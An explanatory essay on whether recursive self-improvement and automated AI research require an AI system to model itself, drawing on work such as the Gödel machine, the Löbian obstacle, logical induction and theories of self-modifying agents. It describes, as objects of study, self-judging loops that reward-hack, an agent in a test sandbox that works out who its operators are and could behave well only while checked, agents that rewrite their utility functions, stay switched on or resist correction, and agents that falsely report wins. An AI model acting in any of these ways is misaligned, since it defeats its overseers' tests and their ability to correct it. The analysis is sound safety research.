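# Does automating AI research require a system to model itself accurately?

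## What it would mean for an AI system to model itself

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system is then better at producing the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

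Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, one of the founding events of AI research. Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) looked back on half a century of failed attempts and noted that the hope of unlimited self-improvement had been nicknamed the "bootstrap fallacy". Today AI companies use their own systems to write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas for the next generation of systems. By May 2026 the language model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

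People disagree about whether such a process needs the system to have a self-model, meaning internal information, in any form, that lets it predict facts about itself, such as how it works, what it can do, and how a change would affect it. Some picture a machine that understands its own design well enough to find the weak part and rewrite it, as an engineer would. Others point to evolution, which gave birds wings without any bird knowing how a wing works. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* discusses a similar contrast, drawn by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, between Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona and a termite colony that looks uncannily like it. Gaudí planned the basilica in advance, whereas no termite planned the colony. The paper objects that Dennett still attributes human works to the kind of far-sighted designer that Darwin had removed from explanations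 of nature.

Good's argument does not settle the dispute. He assumes a machine that is skilled at designing machines, and that skill may or may not include knowledge of itself as a machine. Good did write that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, but that requirement applies to the people who build the first one.

### The loop

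Most attempts at automated improvement run a loop of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or discarding it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the mechanism that runs this loop the "improver". Anthropic runs a small version of the loop with every model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In this task, understanding the training code helps Claude a great deal, and it hardly needs to understand itself.

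When a system works on itself, a self-model could help at each step. Proposals can come from blind search, which makes changes without predicting their effects and then tests which ones work. Human researchers do some of this too. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) points out in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it is possible to stumble on a good idea just by trying many things. Informed search uses knowledge about which changes are likely to work. Suppose an agent (a language model that acts in a loop, with tools and memory) keeps failing at long tasks because it loses track of its early results. If it can identify this cause, it can go straight to its memory code instead of possibly running hundreds of trials with reworded instructions. Much of the useful knowledge is general, though. A language model trained on the research literature has plenty of information about what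 improves language models, but this becomes a self-model only when the system applies it to itself, which requires at least the information that it is a language model.

Testing needs no self-model if the system neither sets nor controls the test, an arrangement called external evaluation. A self-model that predicted how a change would turn out could still let the system skip most trials, which matters when a single trial means training a large model. Skipping trials altogether looks unwise on present evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that guide improvement, from formal proof checkers at the top to a system's unaided judgement of its own work at the bottom. Researchers had generally demonstrated stronger self-improvement with the higher-ranked signals. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng,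 2026) describes an experiment in which a model judging its own outputs accepted more and more of them while their accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same. This is reward hacking, in which a measured score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. Such findings are evidence against replacing tests with self-judgement, but they don't settle whether self-knowledge helps a system come up with better proposals.

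The simplest rule is to keep a change if it raises the test score, but this rule is only as reliable as the test. In a robotics study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng also cite, the changes the loop accepted kept passing their tests, yet the robot never succeeded at the target task. A test can also miss side effects. For example, a change that speeds up an agent's coding might make it careless with other people's files, which a coding score would not show. A system that could predict such effects could reject these changes even when they raised the score.

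By the second round, the search has also produced a record of earlier results. A log showing that longer instructions hurt performance three times out of four can be used to predict how the next change will affect the system, so it counts as a crude self-model. A search that starts out blind can therefore become informed even if nobody designed self-knowledge into it.

### Five kinds of self-knowledge

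"Modelling itself" covers at least five different things, and a system can have one of them without the others.

Code access is the ability to read and edit one's own program or weights, as an outside engineer could. (Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a neural network learns in training.) How useful this is to an AI system depends on which part it can access. The harness, which is the code around a language model that manages its search, memory, tools and checks, is largely ordinary text that an agent can open and edit, and in experiments such as AIDE² agents do rewrite their own code. An agent may also be able to copy and edit its weights, but reading them as numbers tells it very little, much as a person can own a full printout of their genome and understand almost none of it. A system can use code access to build a self-model, but it still has to work out predictions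 about itself from what it reads.

Introspective access is knowledge of one's own internal states gained by a route that an outside observer with the same records does not have. A person with a headache knows about it without a mirror or a doctor's notes. If a model rereads its own hesitant transcript and reports that it was unsure, the report does not come from introspective access, because a stranger with the transcript could have reported the same.

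Self-assessment is a system's estimate of whether it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task. A student who leaves an exam expecting a mark of 60 and gets 61 has made an accurate self-assessment. The student may have sensed which answers were shaky, or may have remembered getting about 60 on the last five exams. Either could produce an accurate guess, so accurate self-assessment doesn't prove introspection.

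An AI system has situational awareness if it knows what it is and what circumstances it is in, such as whether it is in training, under test or in ordinary use. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a case in which its researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. None of this would help an agent write better memory code, but it could help an agent behave well only while somebody is checking. The test in the loop would then measure how the agent behaves when checked rather than how it behaves otherwise.

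Whether a system knows its goals is a separate question from whether those goals are stable, meaning that they stay the same when somebody changes the system or a successor replaces it. A baker who hands her shop to her daughter might want it to go on making bread by hand. The baker has to know that she cares about this, and her daughter has to care about it too. Either condition can fail alone. The baker may not think about what she valued until the shop changes, or she may say it plainly and still find her daughter using frozen dough a year later. An automated research loop can raise test scores for many rounds while the system's goals drift, but stability affects whether later systems still pursue what the first one, or the people who built it, wanted.

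### Research automation and recursive self-improvement

An AI system can do AI research without improving itself. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, and notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means fully automating that process, with no human intervention. Anthropic similarly defines it as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. People disagree about how close the field is to that point. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, came out of a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far the automation could go.

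These definitions depend on whether people are still involved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng instead define recursive improvement, in the strict sense, by whether the improvement procedure itself becomes more effective. A process could meet that definition even if people approved every step, and a machine that ran one fixed procedure for years without supervision would not meet it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Correcting a draft helps an agent with one task and saving a new skill helps it with later ones, but development becomes recursive only when the agent modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future changes.

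Whether recursive self-improvement is already happening depends on which of the two ways of drawing the line is used. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group on the subject at an event organised by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group soon had to ask whether the term applies if people still do some of the steps while AI speeds up the rest. If it does, Conitzer observes, it already seems to be happening.

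The strict sense has the advantage that researchers can test it. They can give an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces. Of the 26 studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's sample that claimed a better improver, only 4 made that comparison. Even a positive result would not amount to an explosion, because the remaining improvements may get harder faster than the improver gets better. For the same reason, it does not follow that an agent able to improve its own ability to improve will gain exponentially more with each step, as stated in *recursive self improvement*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed the idea.

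In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and the answer changes what a self-model would have to contain. An agent can read most of what it needs if the self is a harness, but little of use if the self is a set of weights, although it can still generate training data, train on it and see whether the scores improve. The LessWrong page predicts that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks, whose designers did not have it in mind, than for purpose-built systems. Current systems are neural networks, but people and agents avoid much of the difficulty by editing the harness or training on new data, neither of which requires understanding the weights.

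A successor model is a stranger case because it does not exist yet. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked a commercial AI in a single prompt to train as large a language model as it could. The AI trained a small model from scratch that was far weaker than itself. When Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. Knowing how it worked itself would have helped the AI only to the extent that the small model resembled it. If the "self" is a whole laboratory, including its staff, code, computers and models, the relevant knowledge is spread across people's heads and experiment logs. The laboratory could then have a good self-model even if no AI system inside it has one.

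### What "require" can mean

The claim that self-improvement requires a self-model can mean that self-improvement is impossible without one, or only that it is much slower. People also use "requires" more loosely to mean that a self-model is likely to develop during self-improvement, whether or not the process needs one.

Evolution is a useful check on all of these claims. It produced eyes and wings with no self-model guiding the process, so improvement is possible without one. It even changed its own method when natural selection produced sexual reproduction, which altered how new variants arise. But evolution took billions of years, so it doesn't refute the claim about speed. It also produced humans, who model themselves, which gives some support to the idea that self-models arise in the course of improvement.

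Writers do not always distinguish between these meanings. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that to improve itself effectively, an agent must be able to evaluate, reflect on and adapt its own learning, and they count self-assessment as part of this ability. However, they criticize existing agents for using improvement loops that people designed and fixed, which limits how far the agents can scale and adapt. Such a limit makes progress slower or narrower, but not impossible.

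The claim that a self-model is strictly necessary is the easiest to refute, because one working system without a self-model is enough. But an agent that improves its harness without introspective access shows only that improving a harness doesn't require introspection, not that the agent could redesign itself from the ground up or do without self-assessment. A theorem can establish that something is impossible, which experiments cannot, but it applies only where its assumptions hold. A result about the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial, need not apply to a program that tries out its rewrites without such a proof.

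Researchers need controlled experiments to test claims about speed, running the same loop on the same tasks and budget with and without some piece of self-knowledge. Tests of current models' self-knowledge are a first step in testing the claim that self-models arise along the way. They can show that a self-model exists, but not that self-improvement produced it or that any loop uses it. Observing AI companies provides the least evidence about whether a self-model is necessary. People there still choose the goals, judge the results and bring their own knowledge of the systems, and nobody can repeat the companies' work without that knowledge. Outsiders also see only what the companies decide to publish, and Chen, Wang and Qu note that this hides the most about the most advanced work.

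## Proofs about programs that rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine needs more self-knowledge than any other design for a self-improving program, because it requires a proof before every rewrite. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) allowed it to rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that chooses rewrites. A proof about a program has to start from a description of the program and of the computer that runs it, so the machine has both from the start.

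### The Gödel machine

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world and collects rewards. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and it can be a poor one. Meanwhile a proof searcher generates candidate programs and tries to prove that switching to them would pay. Its proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given:

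- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the machine's memory. One might state that the counter for the next instruction goes up by one at each step unless a particular bit signals a jump.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at the start, which include the text of the software itself.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They can be weak, for example that the inputs follow some computable probability distribution.
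- Utility axioms define the goal, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Related axioms put a cost on every computation, including the search for proofs.

To switch to a candidate, the machine has to prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. It always has the same form, for some time t:

utility if the machine switches at t > utility if it does not switch at t

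A short routine checks that the proof ends in a statement of this form and that there is still time before t. It then waits until t and transfers control to the candidate, which can rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

The present software would keep searching if the machine did not switch, so the utility of not switching accounts for any better candidates that the search would find later. If waiting for one of them were the better choice, the target theorem would be false. Schmidhuber proves each switch to be globally optimal in the sense that it beats waiting for an alternative, given the utility function, axioms and search procedure that the machine started with, but the new program need not be the best one possible.

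The machine only needs to prove which utility is higher, so it doesn't have to calculate either one exactly. Suppose it starts with a general method with an enormously long set-up phase, in an environment where pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward. A short proof then shows that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever.

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still be wrong. If they put the time for a multiplication at one step and the chip takes three, the machine could prove that a rewrite will speed it up and end up slower. The machine can also read its own memory and add what it finds to its theorems. If a reading contradicts a false axiom, the system becomes inconsistent, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that any given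 rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber accepts that physical hardware makes errors and suggests axioms that give probabilities for what it will do. This removes some of the contradictions, but the probabilities have to be right.

The machine also cannot reliably read some parts of itself. The instruction counter, for example, changes while the reading routine runs. The design leaves such readings out of the proofs, although the machine can sometimes work out their values by analysing its code.

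The Gödel machine therefore has code access and a very detailed self-model, but it doesn't need introspective access, because an engineer with the same axioms and a copy of its memory could derive the same theorems. People write the basic facts about the machine into its axioms, so its self-model starts out only as accurate as those axioms.

### Containing oneself and predicting oneself

A program that contains its own full description sounds impossible, because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that there is no such difficulty. An English instruction shows the trick:

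Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction produces the instruction itself. The phrase appears once as something to do and once as something to copy, so there is no regress. Kleene's recursion theorem generalises this. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. Such a program could count its own characters or search for proofs about itself. Schmidhuber relies on the same fact when he notes that software can include a program that prints the software.

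A program can therefore obtain its own text easily, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out any general method for predicting what that text will do. Kleene's theorem gives a quick way to see why. Suppose a checker could take any program and correctly report whether it ever prints the number 4. We could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs the checker on it and does the opposite of what the checker reports. If the checker reports that the program prints 4, the program stops without printing anything, and otherwise it prints 4. The checker is wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

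The argument works for any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. For a fixed list of problems, "solves more of these problems than the current version" is such a property, so no method can correctly sort all possible rewrites into improvements and failures.

However, Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program containing only the instruction "print 4" prints 4. A Gödel machine can also ignore any program whose behavior it can't settle. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

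The machine misses any good rewrite that it lacks the axioms or the time to prove useful, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it could never prove a target theorem. He isn't worried by this, because if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". He dismisses the problem too quickly, since people often adopt changes without proof because the changes worked when they tried them.

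### The Löbian obstacle

A harder problem arises when the new program will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" properties repeat from one version of an agent to the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls a set of properties tiling if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them.

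Consider a program that controls the valve on a boiler, with settings from 1 to 9. It chooses a setting only after proving in a formal system, T, that the setting is safe. The program could replace itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but it will do this only if it can prove that whatever the successor chooses will be safe. For setting 7, the proof would go like this:

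1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that if the successor chooses 7, then T contains a proof that 7 is safe.
2. The parent adds that if T contains a proof that 7 is safe, then 7 is safe.
3. It follows that if the successor chooses 7, then 7 is safe.

An engineer who trusts T would accept step 2, but the parent has to prove it inside T. Löb's theorem (1955) shows that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T can already prove S. The parent can therefore prove step 2 for setting 7 only if it can already prove that 7 is safe.

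The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence, much as Kleene's theorem uses a self-referring program. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then S".

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Putting the two together, T proves S. So if T proves L, then T proves S, and this whole argument fits inside T.
2. Now assume that T also proves "if T proves S, then S". Combined with the previous step, this gives "if T proves L, then S".
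3. But that sentence is L, so T has proved L.
4. T can verify this as well, and from L and the fact that T proves L, it follows that S.

The argument applies to any S. Suppose setting 9 would burst the boiler and the parent can prove this. To approve the successor, the parent would still need to prove "if T contains a proof that 9 is safe, then 9 is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove both that 9 is safe and that it isn't. A parent that could complete step 2 for all nine settings would therefore be using an inconsistent system, and its proofs would be worthless.

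The parent could get round this by proving that particular settings are safe and restricting the successor to those, or by running the successor's whole search in advance. Either way, it would do much of the successor's work itself, which defeats the purpose of building a faster system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore wanted results that hold even when the parent can't predict what the successor will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vingean reflection*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its makers could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was playing to win.

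The obstacle affects how often the machine is likely to prove a target theorem, but it doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which concerns what follows once the machine has proved one. If a rewrite keeps a proof searcher, the new software will make further rewrites based on what it proves. To show in advance that those rewrites will be good, the machine seems to need to prove that its own proofs are sound, which Löb's theorem blocks.

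More self-knowledge would not help the parent in the boiler example. It already has complete access to its own code and its successor's, and it knows exactly which rule they both follow, but it can't prove that the rule always leads to safe choices.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is for each successor to use a weaker system than its parent. Let T+1 be T with an added principle that whatever T proves is true. A parent that reasons in T+1 can complete step 2 for a successor that uses T, but this successor can't approve another one that uses T. A line of agents that starts at T+10 can approve ten generations before it must stop. Starting at an infinite level only delays the end, because any descending sequence of ordinals, which extend counting past infinity, is finite. Each agent can also prove less than its parent.

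Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. They built an endless chain of systems where each trusts the next on a condition that depends on its place in the chain. The systems can verify the condition for any given place but can't prove that it holds for all of them, which blocks Löb's argument. In one version, the condition for place n is that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Agents can then approve successors forever without falling below T, but these agents also prove that ZF contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

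Their other construction adds an unknown number k to T, and each generation uses up one unit of k. We can see from outside the system that k may be as large as we like, but nothing inside the system fixes its value. It is also unclear what a real agent would believe about the world if it believed in k.

In 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments where they can prove certain basic facts about their surroundings. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, then showed that this result applies to environments with a particular pattern of cause and effect. Such agents need proofs about their surroundings before they can approve anything, which is a demanding requirement outside a mathematical model. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this research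 took place, announced further work by Fallenstein and Soares on making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable.

Other researchers have given up certainty instead. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-developed theory of this kind. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probability of a statement is treated as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices don't allow any trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses to make unlimited profits.

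A logical inductor has a form of self-knowledge. It learns whether a pattern in its own probabilities holds, as long as the pattern is easy to write down. It can even handle the sentence "the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 80% on day n", which is false if the inductor gives it a high probability and true if it gives it a low one. As n grows, the probability it assigns on day n gets so close to 80% that no fast trader can profit by guessing which side of 80% it will fall on.

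Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an inductor can have something close to the trust that the boiler program lacked. For any computable bound, an inductor that learns from the theorems of a consistent system T becomes nearly certain that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than that bound. It never becomes certain that T is consistent in general. The difference might not matter much in practice, because a successor will only read finitely many proofs.

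Inductors also trust their later judgements. Roughly, on the assumption that it will one day give a statement a probability above 70%, an inductor gives the statement at least about 70% now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which also presents these results, points out that the theorem allows only limited-precision access to the future beliefs. This is because of self-referring sentences such as "tomorrow the inductor will give this sentence less than 50%". Anyone who knew for sure that tomorrow's figure would be below 50% could be certain that the sentence was true, and so should not adopt that figure.

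These results are a long way from a usable system. According to *Logical Induction*, the algorithm wastes computing power, does not make decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. High probability is also weaker protection than proof when a system replaces itself many times. If each of 1,000 replacements had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them went right would be about 37%.

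Demski and colleagues tried to prove tiling for agents that maximise expected utility. They used updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation it would face. Their main theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know that its future actions will follow from its decision rule, but not what those actions will be, so its self-model can be much less detailed than the Gödel machine's.

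But the theorem also needs a strong assumption about self-assessment. The agent's estimate of how well its future choice will turn out must be at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call their results mathematical sketches, and they allow each self-modification to change only one response to one observation.

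Proving less about each rewrite may be more realistic. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests that programs that modify themselves should have to attach proofs to their changes, and argues that progress in software verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting. An agent might prove only that a rewrite will never delete its log files, and rely on testing to show whether the rewrite is an improvement.

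### What rewriting alone cannot add

All of these results concern the difficulty of being certain, or nearly certain, about a rewrite before making it. A program that tests its rewrites instead avoids that difficulty. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, replaced proofs of usefulness with benchmark tests.

The more basic limits on self-modification apply with or without proofs. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, defines A as all the answers that a system can look up or ask for. C(A) is the set of yes-or-no tasks that some program could always answer correctly using A, given unlimited time and memory. Suppose a system changes its problem solver, its tests and the procedure that produces its improvements. Lu proves that if a program with access to A could make all these changes, any task the system can then decide was already in C(A), because one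 fixed program could simulate the entire process, including the rewrites.

A system therefore cannot overcome the limits on prediction by rewriting itself. However often it does so, it will never be able to determine, for every program that uses A, whether the program eventually stops. Adding a finite training file doesn't change this, because a program could have included the file from the start. But a new outside source of answers may let an agent that consults it solve new tasks without any change to the agent's code.

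Lu stresses that this does not limit practical improvement. C(A) includes tasks that a given system has not yet learned to do, or can do only very slowly. A program that stores the answers to more and more questions can keep getting faster on a growing range of inputs while staying within C(A). Lu also tested a program that revised its own method for choosing questions while learning a rule from a teacher. When the usual inputs changed, the program could guarantee the right answer for about 50% of inputs on average during learning, compared with 9% for a version that could not revise its method. A simple greedy method reached 53% with less computation.

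Another of Lu's results concerns whether a system can tell that it has finished learning. For example, a teacher's hidden rule might be to add up some of the last three binary digits of a number and answer 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. A learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. The rule could be to add the last two digits or to use only the third digit from the end, since both fit all three answers, but they give different answers for the number 1. The question about 6 added no information, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determined the answer for 6. If the learner had asked about 1 instead, it would have known the rule for certain.

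The learner can be certain only because it was told what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no general method can extract this sort of information from arbitrary programs. He also compared several ways of deciding when to stop asking the teacher. Stopping when the learner's predictions stopped changing left it with an error rate above 2% in 193 of 600 trials in the setting where this method did worst. Checking the learner on fresh questions with known answers never left an error rate that high in the same setting, but it took about 1,000 answers per trial and sometimes never reached a decision to stop. A learner that knew the structure of the problem needed 12 answers on average and always found the exact rule.

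Finally, a system cannot obtain missing information by rewriting itself. Suppose a person privately chooses one of two goals, and nothing the system can observe depends on the choice. Lu shows that no rule can then guarantee the right answer, but a single truthful message from the person would be enough.

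## Theories of agents that can change their own goals

Even if a system starts with the right goal, a rewrite could change it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and a March 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that capable systems would take great care to prevent this. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to improve itself, because speeding up its algorithms will make it perform better for the rest of its life. But a modification that slightly alters its goals could make its whole future turn out badly by its current standards. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, and then works against everything it used to want.

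Steve Omohundro concluded that AI systems will protect their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He also concluded that they will want to understand themselves in detail before changing anything, so "virtually every system will have a strong drive to model itself very carefully". By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it.

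Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. A system might have a strange utility function that rewards it for changing the function itself. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory, if it expected never to use them. It might also give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals, because a credible threat to retaliate would deter them.

An agent could want to keep its goal without being able to tell which changes would alter it. It could also foresee exactly what a change would do to its goal and make the change anyway. Later mathematical work distinguished the desire to keep a goal from the ability to predict what would alter it.

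### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled an agent whose every action has two parts. The first part does something in the world, such as moving a knight in chess. In one version of the model, the second part selects the agent's next policy, the rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. In the other version, it selects the next utility function, which scores each history between 0 and 1 and determines the later policy. An agent stays unchanged by selecting its current policy or utility function.

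The agent values an action by the utility it expects to follow:

value = E[u(h1) + γ·u(h2) + γ²·u(h3) + …]

Here h1 is the history after the present step, h2 the history one step later, and so on. E is an average over what the agent thinks might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. For an agent that can change itself, the formula leaves open which utility function does the scoring and which policy takes the later actions. Everitt and colleagues compared three possibilities:

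- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores every step with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even after a modification.
- A realistic agent also scores every step with its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have.

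Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. We can compare how the three agents would respond using made-up numbers. Each game is one step and γ is 0.9, so the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. If the agent keeps playing properly, it expects 0.6 points a game. If it issues the command, it still plays the present game properly, but loses every later game because all moves look equally good to it.

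| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of issuing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Issues the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Plays on |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general theorem for each row. A hedonistic agent always has an incentive to install a utility function that guarantees a score of 1 at every step, because no policy can do better. The agent might then care only about staying switched on to keep its perfect score, and might be hard to stop. Better self-prediction would not help. The theorem still holds if the agent correctly foresees that its later self will play badly, because its later self will score those defeats as 1. Self-knowledge is part of the danger here, since the agent has to know what the command does to want to use it.

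An ignorant agent assigns an action the same value whether or not the action modifies the agent, so it may or may not modify itself at any step. It can ruin itself by accident, as a Mars rover might damage its own computer by driving into a rock.

The third theorem is that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy only changes into agents that act equally well by its original utility function. If a successor would do worse after some possible observation, keeping the current policy would have a higher expected utility, so the agent would not select that successor. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way.

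The realistic agent needs a self-model because it has to predict how a modification would change its later actions. It doesn't need introspective access or knowledge of why its code works. It also has to judge the future by its present utility function, and whether it does so depends on how it is built rather than on what it knows. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's drive works only when an agent meets both conditions.

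### Where the foresight comes from

The model assumes that the agent has self-knowledge. The agent selects its next policy as part of its action, so it always knows what it is about to become. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and name learning about the consequences of self-modification as an important next step. Their agent can also calculate exactly how good each successor would be, so it does not face the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor's proofs.

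A simple test shows one way an agent could learn some of this. In the whisky and gold environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent crosses a small grid to reach some gold. On the way it can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, estimates how well the best policy would do if the agent could carry it out. It therefore values the whisky as though the agent would still walk straight to the gold afterwards, much as an ignorant agent would. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, bases its estimates on the moves the agent actually makes, including the random ones, so it learns to avoid the whisky.

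The Sarsa agent's record of poor scores after drinking serves as a crude self-model, which the agent builds by trial instead of being given a description of itself. This works only for changes that the agent can try and later judge by the same standard. If the chess agent tried the "return 1" command, its new utility function would give the result a perfect score, and the agent would have no reason to undo the change.

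The theorem on realistic agents also doesn't rule out reward hacking. Even an agent with foresight can hack its reward while keeping its goal stable, if the goal is badly defined. Everitt and colleagues point out that, although the theorem shows the agent won't change its utility function, the agent might still change the chess program to report victories that never happened. Omohundro considered a similar case, in which a robot that aims to maximize its internal count of wins finds that it can increase the count without playing. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what happens in the world.

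### Whether agents must judge by their present goals

The realistic agent keeps its goal because, by definition, it scores the future with its present utility function. Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that abandoning a goal never makes an agent fail to take the means to a goal it has, because the agent no longer has the goal when the failure occurs.

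Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. Southan and coauthors hold that she isn't irrational if she leaves the button alone. A critic replied in the LessWrong discussion of their paper that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without keeping the goal. The reply seems right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, rather than to achieve whatever she happens to want tomorrow. Southan agreed in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claimed only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid giving it up.

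So the theorem shows that agents of a particular design will protect their goals, not that every capable agent will. Designers may have reasons to want another design. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant that function to improve as the agent learned, the agent would want to modify itself to stop learning. It might also stop itself from exploring, since exploration reduces utility in the short run. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for changing a goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The method applies to goals that don't include their own preservation, and under a further condition the agent otherwise acts as it would have under the original goal.

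### Small mistakes that grow

The realistic agent also never makes a bad choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it sometimes does. They considered an agent that starts out as an ε-optimiser, which means that its choices give up at most ε of the discounted utility it could have expected at the start. If it can modify itself, then by step t the expected loss over the rest of its life can be as large as

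min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

The second term is the most utility any agent can collect, so an agent whose loss reaches it has lost everything. The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as a loss of γ^(t−1)·δ at the start. The agent tolerates a discounted loss of up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t.

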